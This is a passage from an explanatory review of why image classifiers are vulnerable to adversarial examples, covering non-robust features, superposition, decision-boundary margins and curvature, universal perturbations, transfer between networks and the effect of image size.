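The last two rows differ only in the network used as the filter, so the robustness in the third row must come from the training images. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered robust accuracy by at most two points, which makes gradient masking unlikely. Networks of other designs trained on the new images gave the same results, which is evidence against the possibility that the images encode the robust network's weights.

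The network trained on filtered images was much less robust than the original robust network, with 48% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.25, compared with 82%. Part of this gap came from the difference between filtered and ordinary images. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, robust accuracy was 62% on test images filtered in the same way, but 48% on ordinary ones.

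### Training on wrongly labelled images

The best-known experiment in the paper tests whether the fragile features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations could teach a network the right classes:

1. Give each CIFAR-10 image a target class t, either at random or by moving every label to the next class in the list, so that aeroplanes become cars and cars become birds.
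2. Run 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary network to make it classify the image as t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This changes each pixel value by about 2.3 of the 255 steps on average.
3. Label the perturbed image t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, then test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

To a person, the perturbed images look like the originals with wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

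The shifted labels provide stronger evidence, even though they give the lower score. In that training set, the object a person sees in each picture perfectly predicts its label, but the rule linking them is wrong. A network that learned this rule would label aeroplanes as cars and fail on ordinary images. The new network followed the rule on only 16.2% of the test images.

With random targets, a perturbation might also add a trace of the target's robust features. To check, the team computed the perturbations against a robust network instead. Training on random targets then gave 25.2% accuracy, so some robust information does leak through. With shifted labels, accuracy was only 5.8%, and the network gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the images. Leakage can therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, but can hardly explain the 43.7% with shifted labels.

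These results are hard to reconcile with the boundary-tilting view's suggestion that perturbations exploit accidental patterns in one training sample. Such patterns wouldn't help on new images, yet the networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (shifted) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. The same reasoning rules out the combinations of a robust feature and a meaningless pattern, because learning the meaningless part wouldn't help a network classify new images.

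Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial perturbation works this way. Preetum Nakkiran built some that contain no useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that fragile features also occur outside everyday photographs. But a feature that is useful on average can still mislead in particular cases. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary ones do, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features.

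### Transfer, and a metric that comes from the data

If fragile features belong to the data, different networks trained on similar images should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of each design. The designs that learned more from the shifted-label images were also fooled more often. With only five designs, this is modest evidence that shared features explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

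Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem with a closed-form solution. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. In effect, it measures the length of a step v as √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), a metric learned from the data. The attacker's budget instead limits the step's ordinary ℓ2 length. A direction is a non-robust feature if a step along it can be short in ℓ2 but long in the learned metric. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction, so that the two metrics agree up to scale.

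If μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the classifier's weights are 1 and 10. A point at the class mean has a score of 2 and a margin of 2/√101, or about 0.20. A classifier that used only the first value would have a margin of 1 there, but its error rate would be 15.9% instead of 7.9%. The boundary is tilted again, but here the tilt comes from real information rather than overfitting.

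For small budgets, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The extra terms inflate the small variances most. With λ = 10, the variances in the example become 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The margin at the class mean rises to 0.82 and the error rate to 13.9%. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means falls from 79° to 35°. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as the reason why the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

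### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns a network uses, but not how it stores them. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The layer's state is then h = Σaᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can use superposition, which means storing many more than n features by letting their directions overlap a little.

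Overlapping features interfere with each other. When feature i is present with strength aᵢ, it adds aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) to the reading of feature j. Ordinary images contain only a few features at once, so these false readings are small, and the network can learn a negative bias that suppresses them.

An attacker isn't restricted to combinations that occur in ordinary images. Suppose a target feature overlaps with many others by ε₁, ε₂ and so on (overlaps here, not budgets). Changing each of the others by δᵢ changes the reading of the target by

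Σδᵢεᵢ

If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker changes each one by 0.05 in the right direction, each contributes only 0.005, but together they contribute 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the near-linear view, with features in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that perturbations look like noise because they alter many features that share the target's directions but are otherwise unrelated to it.

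The attacker's budget limits this effect. If the total change in the features has an ℓ2 length of at most B, interference can add at most B√(Σεᵢ²), which is B in the example. Using the whole budget on the target feature would also gain B, and dividing it optimally between the target feature and the interfering ones gains √2 B. Interference of this size therefore raises the attacker's gain by 41% in a single layer. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage builds up across layers, because each layer's false readings are inputs to the next.

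### Changing superposition in small models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first linked adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first rebuilt feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they look like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can change the first rebuilt feature by perturbing the other inputs. Unlimited training data wouldn't necessarily remove the ε weights, because overlapping storage can be the best solution for the task. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations of 10% of the average input length. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to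 guess how much of the fragility of real networks comes from superposition.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and tested whether the effect also runs the other way. Their models compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis varied this number by changing the sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent, because models store more features when each one is rarer. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

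Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are tested, which makes the models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should by themselves make a model harder to attack, because fewer of its ReLUs pass a gradient, so the true effect may be larger than measured.

The reverse direction was tested by training the same models on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, these adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained ones. In one pair examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

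In real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows such a network's true features or how to change its superposition directly. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one ordinarily and the others adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary and should do worse when the layer holds more overlapping features. The autoencoders' error was lower for the more robust networks, which fits the hypothesis, although their activations could be easier to rebuild for some other reason. PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack FGSM raised it only to 128.

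### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

A stricter test is whether the overlaps predict which perturbation an attack will find. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task to test this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the right class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum, so the true class of a perturbed input is always known. A linear network has to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

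In such a network, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to vᵢ · (v_k − v_j), where vᵢ is the direction that stores class i. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. An attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for class 1 by −1, for class 2 by +1 and for class 3 by −1.41, so the largest change is in a class that is neither the source nor the target. If v₃ were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the evidence for class 3.

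The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. This is not very surprising, since PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient direction of a linear network. The experiments that varied the amount of crowding are stronger evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions and 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions, so crowding matters far more than the number of classes.

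Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why perturbations transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of the perturbations transferred. When inputs for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. In their account, features that occur together in the data lead different networks to learn the same overlaps, which makes them vulnerable to the same attack.

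The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of a vision transformer, a type of image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes other than the source and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions. In one case, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

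But the network was about equally fragile at every width. With a budget of 2/255, its accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the fragility isn't a side effect of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50% to 77% over the same range. Relieving the crowding in the last layer therefore hardly helped, and the share of initially correct images that stayed correct under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. In these networks, the overlaps between classes affect the form of the perturbation but don't determine how easy it is to find one. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

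### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction in December 2025 and found that it often fails. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring the rebuilding error. If feature i has a share pᵢ of all the activation in a layer, the effective number of features is

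F = exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

The effect of adversarial training on the number of features depended on how hard the task was for the network. When networks distinguished only two classes, the number grew by up to 100%, and with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Networks with one small hidden layer lost features, while those with a large one gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, and the deep layers ended up with as many as four times more.

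This result doesn't directly contradict Gorton and Lewis, who also used ResNet-18. They trained on ImageNet, which is much harder than CIFAR-10, so their networks may have had no spare capacity. The measures also differ. F counts how many features a layer uses but not how much they interfere, and a layer could add features while arranging them to interfere less. Still, a network that becomes more robust while its deep layers come to use four times as many features is a serious problem for any simple link between superposition and fragility. Bereska and colleagues say their results don't establish causation.

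In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. This would connect the fragile-feature and overlapping-feature accounts. Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy model, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the 70 faint features stood for non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped the 70 faint features and kept the 30 strong ones. With ordinary training, the model kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

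The match is perfect, but the design of the experiment made it likely. The model's only task is to rebuild its input, so there is no class for a feature to predict, and "non-robust" means faint. Errors are squared, so losing a faint feature adds about 900 times less to the loss than losing a strong one. The attack can change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is five times the highest value a faint feature can take. Training against such an attack is therefore likely to remove the faint features first. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary ones.

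In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) found 26% fewer active features on one task in an adversarially trained version of the language model GPT-2 Small. Elimadi's explanation could also apply where Bereska and colleagues saw the number of features fall, such as in the early layers of ResNet-18, but nobody has checked whether the features lost there are non-robust in Ilyas's sense. It can't explain why the number of features grew in the deep layers.

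### Two readings of the relabelling experiment

Both accounts have to explain how a network trained on wrongly labelled images can learn to classify ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a perturbation towards "cat" adds faint patterns that real photographs of cats also contain, so a network trained on the perturbed images learns these patterns and recognises them in the test images.

Gorton and Lewis suggest instead, though they didn't test the idea, that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some computation. On this view, an image perturbed towards "cat" contains traces of many real features that happen to overlap with "cat" in the attacked network, and a new network can learn something from them.

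The idea that perturbations exploit overlapping features does not easily explain why a new network trained on perturbed images, labelled with the attack's target class, can classify ordinary images. If the attacked network happened to store "wheel" close to "cat", a perturbation towards "cat" would contain traces of wheels, and a new network that learned to associate wheels with cats would do worse on ordinary images. To explain the result, the overlaps would have to follow the data, so that "cat" overlaps mainly with features that cats or similar animals have. Results from Stevinson and colleagues give this some support, as their image networks developed similar overlaps from different random starts and stored "cat" relatively close to "dog".

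The best attack also changes the image partly along the target's own feature. In the example with 100 overlaps of 0.1, that part makes up half of the perturbation's squared length. A new network could learn from that part directly, but it would then be learning a useful pattern that a small change can add to an image, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues mean by a non-robust feature. The only effect of interference would be to make the pattern easier to exploit.

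The accounts differ more clearly about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust or not by how it responds to changes in the image. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if a network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. If overlap is the main cause, a network with room for every feature should be robust even after ordinary training. If instead the fragile patterns are in the photographs and help to classify them, the network should still use them when it has extra room. The vision transformers stayed fragile when their last layer had room for every class, which favours the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but features in the earlier layers may still have overlapped.

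## What measurements show about the boundary's slope, curvature and position

Researchers can measure where a large network's decision boundary runs, even though they cannot list the features in a photograph or see exactly how the network stores them. The rival explanations predict different results. If a steep, nearly linear response is the cause, the boundary near an image should be almost flat. If the tilting or dimpled-manifold account is right, the boundary should lie close to the images in directions in which images hardly vary. If dimension itself is the cause, classifiers should be easier to fool on larger images, whatever the images show.

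### The size of the margin

The DeepFool attack estimates each image's margin by stepping repeatedly towards a flat approximation of the boundary. The table shows the average margin for each of six networks as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. The last column gives 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values.

| Network | Dataset | Test error | Average margin | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 20% | 3.6% |
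| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 11% | 3.6% |
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 0.26% |

On ImageNet, a perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the image's norm is enough to change GoogLeNet's classification. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a larger margin. On CIFAR-10, NIN makes half as many errors as LeNet, but its margin is smaller.

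The last column is also the margin that the theorems about random weights predict, up to a constant factor. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet margins are within a factor of two of this value, while the MNIST margins are three to six times as large. On the harder datasets, ordinary training seems to have done little to move the boundary away from the images. This favours the near-linear view, in which the fragility comes from the initial weights. But the theorems' const
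factors are unspecified, and other explanations could produce margins of this size.

### Random directions and aligned ones

Random noise has to be far longer than the distance r from an input to the decision boundary to change the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that if the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, the noise needs a length of about √d · r, because only about 1/√d of its length points towards the boundary. An attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a length of only about √(d/m) · r, because the projection of the shortest path onto that subspace keeps about √(m/d) of its length.

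For a 224×224 colour image, √d is 388. By this formula, GoogLeNet's margin of 0.19% corresponds to random noise 74% as long as the image. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation only ten times the margin, or 1.9% of the image's length.

Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on two LeNets, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet networks. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.01 times the prediction when the attack could use a quarter of the dimensions, and 1.04 to 1.10 times when it could use 1%. In one demonstration, the attack could add only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random. A combination of these words made a network label a photograph "pineapple", though the altered picture looked the same as the original.

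For curved boundaries, their proof requires the radius of curvature to be at least 5d/m times the margin, or 500 times the margin for an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions. This radius is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices instead. The boundary between any two classes looked nearly straight in these slices.

The close match is good evidence that the boundary is almost flat at this scale, as the near-linear view predicts. But the margin is an input to the formula, which would hold equally well for a network with a margin ten times as large. Flatness therefore explains why random noise is harmless, but not why the boundary is so close.

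Flat boundaries also fit badly with Szegedy's early suggestion that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested this by searching for paths between pairs of inputs that CaffeNet put in the same class, requiring every sampled point along a path to keep that label. They found such a path for all 3,000 pairs. In a third of the pairs, one input was a photograph from another class that an attack had altered so that CaffeNet put it in the shared class. In another third, one input was a perturbed array of random pixels. The misclassified images therefore seem to lie in the same connected region as the real members of the class.

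### A few curved directions

The same team measured the curvature directly on two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NIN. Let F be the difference between the two class scores that are tied at a point on the boundary, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Along a direction v of length 1 that lies in the boundary, the curvature is

κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

and 1/|κ| is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. At the boundary points nearest to 1,000 test images, most of the 3,071 principal curvatures were close to zero, and a few were large.

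The boundary curved strongly along largely the same directions from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images was also strongly curved along them. The leading directions look like small patches of stripes when shown as pictures. Noise confined to the 200 leading directions changed many more labels than noise at right angles to them.

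A random vector has 25% of its length within these 200 directions. Adversarial perturbations have 60% to 64%, and the difference between two photographs has 9% to 10%. In squared length, photographs therefore vary about a seventh as much along these sensitive directions as along an average direction. This supports the idea, common to the tilting and dimpled-manifold accounts, that networks are most fragile along directions in which images differ little. The support is limited because a few coarse patterns account for most of the variation between photographs, so photographs vary less than average along most directions. Also, more than half of the perturbations' squared length lies outside the 200 directions.

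### Universal perturbations

If the sensitive directions are the same for most images, a single pattern should be able to fool a network on most of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns for six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. On 50,000 new images, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the predicted labels. For GoogLeNet, a pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30%. A pattern built for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

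A flat boundary explains part of this. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction gives the boundary's orientation near that image. For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most of these paths, taken from many images, lie close to a subspace with few dimensions. They compared three kinds of perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. Random vectors changed 10% of the labels, a random vector from the subspace's 100 leading dimensions changed 38%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%.

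The middle figure is about what a flat boundary predicts. The typical margin was about 50 in the same units. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions has a component of typical size 2,000/√100 = 200 along any one direction. If these components follow a bell curve, about 40% of them exceed 50 toward the boundary. The prediction could never go far above 50%, because a random vector points away from a flat boundary for half of the images.

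Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, showed how curvature removes this limit. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional slice, the boundary is a circle of radius R, and the image lies inside it at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A step at right angles to the shortest path would never reach a flat boundary, but it reaches the circle after a distance of √(2R − 1) in either direction. With R = 60, that distance is about 11.

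A test on LeNet used 100 CIFAR-10 training images to find the directions in which the boundary bends most strongly near the images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the predicted labels of nearly 85% of new images. The vectors were one-fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier on most images, which makes them about 11 margins long by the √d formula. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do as well, and random vectors from the subspace spanned by the shortest paths to the boundary did much worse.

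Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that vulnerability to universal perturbations comes from large curvature, whereas others have attributed vulnerability to linearity or flat boundaries. The two findings are compatible because they concern different distances. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 60 margins is effectively flat for an attack that travels one margin, but its curvature matters for one that travels eleven. Curvature therefore helps to explain why one pattern works on many images, but it isn't needed to explain why each image has a much smaller perturbation of its own.

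Training a network to resist a few universal perturbations doesn't help much, because the subspace contains many others. When the 2016 team trained VGG-F further on images with ten such patterns added, a newly computed pattern still changed 76% of the labels, down from 94%, and further rounds brought no improvement. Adversarial training changes the geometry more. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that the perturbations for individual images lie mostly in a small subspace after ordinary training but not after adversarial training.

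### Directions that fool a second network

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a way to count the independent directions an attacker can use on a single image. The method finds as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible that each raise the loss by a set amount within the budget. The perturbations that also fooled a second network spanned about 25 dimensions.

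If the boundary is flat, the budget determines how many directions fool the first network. When k perturbations are at right angles to each other and equally useful, each can have at most 1/√k of its length along the shortest path to the boundary. A budget of √k times the margin is therefore enough for k directions, and a budget of five times the margin is enough for 25. The count depends on the budget as much as on the network, so a large count is not evidence of a complicated boundary.

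*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that in the same experiments the boundaries of two networks were on average closer to each other than the images were to either boundary, even for adversarially trained networks. A perturbation that goes somewhat past one boundary will then usually cross the other as well, which would explain why so many of the directions transfer.

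*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) seems to conflict with this. It found that the input gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, but that their boundaries lined up very well in a two-dimensional slice. The perturbation's length can again reconcile the two findings. If only a tenth of that length lies along the second network's shortest path to a flat boundary, the perturbation still reaches the boundary once it is ten margins long.

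The data determine which directions have small margins. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins separately for coarse patterns, which change slowly across the picture, and for fine ones. On ImageNet networks, the margins were small for coarse patterns and much larger for fine ones. When they trained networks on images with the fine patterns removed, the margins along those patterns grew. They concluded that a network's boundary is close only in directions that help to distinguish the classes.

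Removing fine patterns from the training images made the network less sensitive to them. This favours the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which fragile directions carry real information about the class. It also counts against Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's version of the codimension argument, in which the network keeps random weights in directions along which the training images never vary. If those weights were the main source of fragility, removing the patterns should not have reduced the network's sensitivity to them.

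### Penalising curvature

Two experiments linked greater linearity to greater robustness. The near-linear view predicts the opposite, because it attributes networks' vulnerability to their being too linear. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around each image. They then trained networks without adversarial images, adding a penalty on how much the input gradient changes over a short step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists their network at 38.50% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 44.04% for Mądry's network.

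In 2019, Qin and colleagues penalised the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

They also penalised the slope in the direction where this gap was largest. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 52.84%, well above Mądry's. On ImageNet they reported 47% at 4/255, a record at the time, and training was much faster than adversarial training.

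Slope and curvature are separate quantities, and both help the attacker. Over a distance t, the loss rises by about gt + ½νt², where g is the slope and ν the curvature. A linear function has no curvature, so it is fragile only if it is steep. Suppose the attacker needs a rise of 1. With g = 1 and ν = 10, this takes a distance of 0.36. Removing the curvature increases the distance to 1, and also reducing the slope to 0.1 increases it to 10.

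A linear loss can't be very steep around a well-classified image, because cross-entropy is never negative. If the loss is exactly linear within the budget and a perturbation δ raises it, then −δ lowers it by the same amount. The loss can't fall by more than its starting value L(x), so it can't rise by more than L(x) either (leaving aside the limits on pixel values). If the loss deviates from its linear approximation by at most γ, it can reach at most 2L(x) + 2γ within the budget. When this bound is below log 2, no perturbation within the budget can change a correct label.

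Goodfellow's argument concerned the class scores, which can be linear when the loss isn't. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the true class's score minus the other class's score. If a perturbation lowers s at a constant rate from 5 to −5, the scores change linearly, while the loss stays near zero at first and then climbs to about 5. Straightening the loss over the same distance requires s to change more slowly. The penalties therefore reduce the steepness of the scores, which is what makes classifiers vulnerable according to the near-linear view, so their success doesn't refute that view.

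Simon-Gabriel's regularisation experiments also point to slope, at least for very small perturbations. It is still unclear whether slope or curvature matters more at the usual perturbation budgets. To settle this, researchers could train one set of networks whose class scores have the same slope but different curvature, and another set with the same curvature but different slopes, then see which property predicts the margin.

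*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) shows that a smooth loss can be a misleading sign of robustness. The study recorded each step of 20-step PGD attacks on copies of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothes. One copy was adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 and another with 0.2. Their average losses at the end of the attack were similar, at 0.39 and 0.44, but at a budget of 0.2 the first had a robust accuracy of 8% and the second 68%.

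This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so similar losses are expected. The difference in gradient direction is more interesting. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 for the first network but only 0.20 for the second. Yet the second network withstood the larger budget, so a stable gradient direction isn't necessary for robustness. Where the loss is almost flat, the gradient can change direction sharply without helping the attacker much.

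### Image size

Tanay and Griffin dispute the near-linear argument that larger images should be easier to fool because many small changes add up. A larger image adds terms to the attacker's change, w · r, but also to the score that the change has to overcome, w · x. If the pixels and weights keep the same distribution, both grow at the same rate.

They tested this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST, after enlarging the digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation and adding slight noise to every pixel. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at 28 pixels per side and 31 at 200. Per pixel, this is 0.16 at both sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate on unmodified digits was 2.7% at both sizes.

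Deep networks behaved differently when Simon-Gabriel's and Shafahi's teams enlarged CIFAR-10 and MNIST images, perhaps because of how the weights are set. A linear classifier trained for the widest margin spreads its weight evenly over neighbouring pixels that carry the same information. A deep network starts with random weights that differ from pixel to pixel, and training does not even them out if neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The noise that Tanay and Griffin added would also have discouraged uneven weights.

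In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures instead of enlarging small ones, because enlarging an image adds no new detail. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and synthetic images that the network had to trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four kinds of training or defence, four image sizes and the three datasets. They measured the smallest mean squared change per pixel value that let PGD fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the square root of this figure for the most robust network at each size, in steps of the 8-bit scale.

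| Dataset | 64 pixels per side | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Larger images were easier to fool on all three datasets. From the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. These results lie between two predictions. If Tanay and Griffin's argument held for deep networks, the mean squared change wouldn't fall at all. If the total ℓ2 length stayed constant, as the theorems about random weights suggest, it would fall 39-fold, because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest.

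Some undefended networks did worse than either prediction. For a ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the average change fell about 130-fold, to 0.06 of a step. Rounding the pixels to whole steps would probably undo many perturbations this small. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another are faint, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when a network has to rely on weak cues.

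One of the four designs is a partial control because it uses CLIP, which first resizes every picture to 224×224 pixels. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version still fell 6.5-fold as the original images grew. The number of values an attacker can adjust therefore seems to matter even when the network's input size is fixed. This fits the √(d/m) formula, in which an attacker limited to fewer dimensions needs a longer perturbation.

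The boundary with a chosen class isn't much farther away than the nearest boundary. For images 400 pixels per side, the perturbation had to be on average 1.5 to 2.0 times as large to force a particular wrong label as to cause any error, averaging over the target classes.

The concentration theorems predict this trend, but the images don't meet the theorems' assumptions. The team fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed its volume. For the vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides fell from 0.45 of the pixel range at 32 pixels per side to 0.05 at 96. For a class this thin, the bound from Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes that worked in practice. The boxes may be thinner than the true classes, because the calculation needs more images than each image has pixel values, so the team had to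 make up to 100 altered copies of each original. A box around the whole seed dataset was also thin, with a mean side of 0.10 at 96 pixels, so the thinness of the classes doesn't show that they are well separated.

Dimension matters in practice, but the theorems that hold for any classifier don't explain why. The team leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the images or the design of the networks. One useful experiment would be to take a network trained on 400-pixel images and restrict attacks on it to the coarse patterns that a 64-pixel image can contain. If fooling it then took as large a perturbation as fooling a network trained on the smaller images, the fragility would come from the extra directions available to the attacker. If it was still easier to fool, the cause would have to be something the network had learned from the larger images.

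### On and off the image manifold

The tilting and dimpled-manifold accounts predict that the shortest path to the boundary leaves the image manifold. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows exactly where their manifold lies. In 2019, Stutz and colleagues avoided the problem by generating pictures of letters in many fonts, with known shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Ordinary attacks on networks trained on these pictures moved almost perpendicular to the manifold. Attacks that stayed on the manifold by changing only the settings used to generate a letter could also fool the networks.

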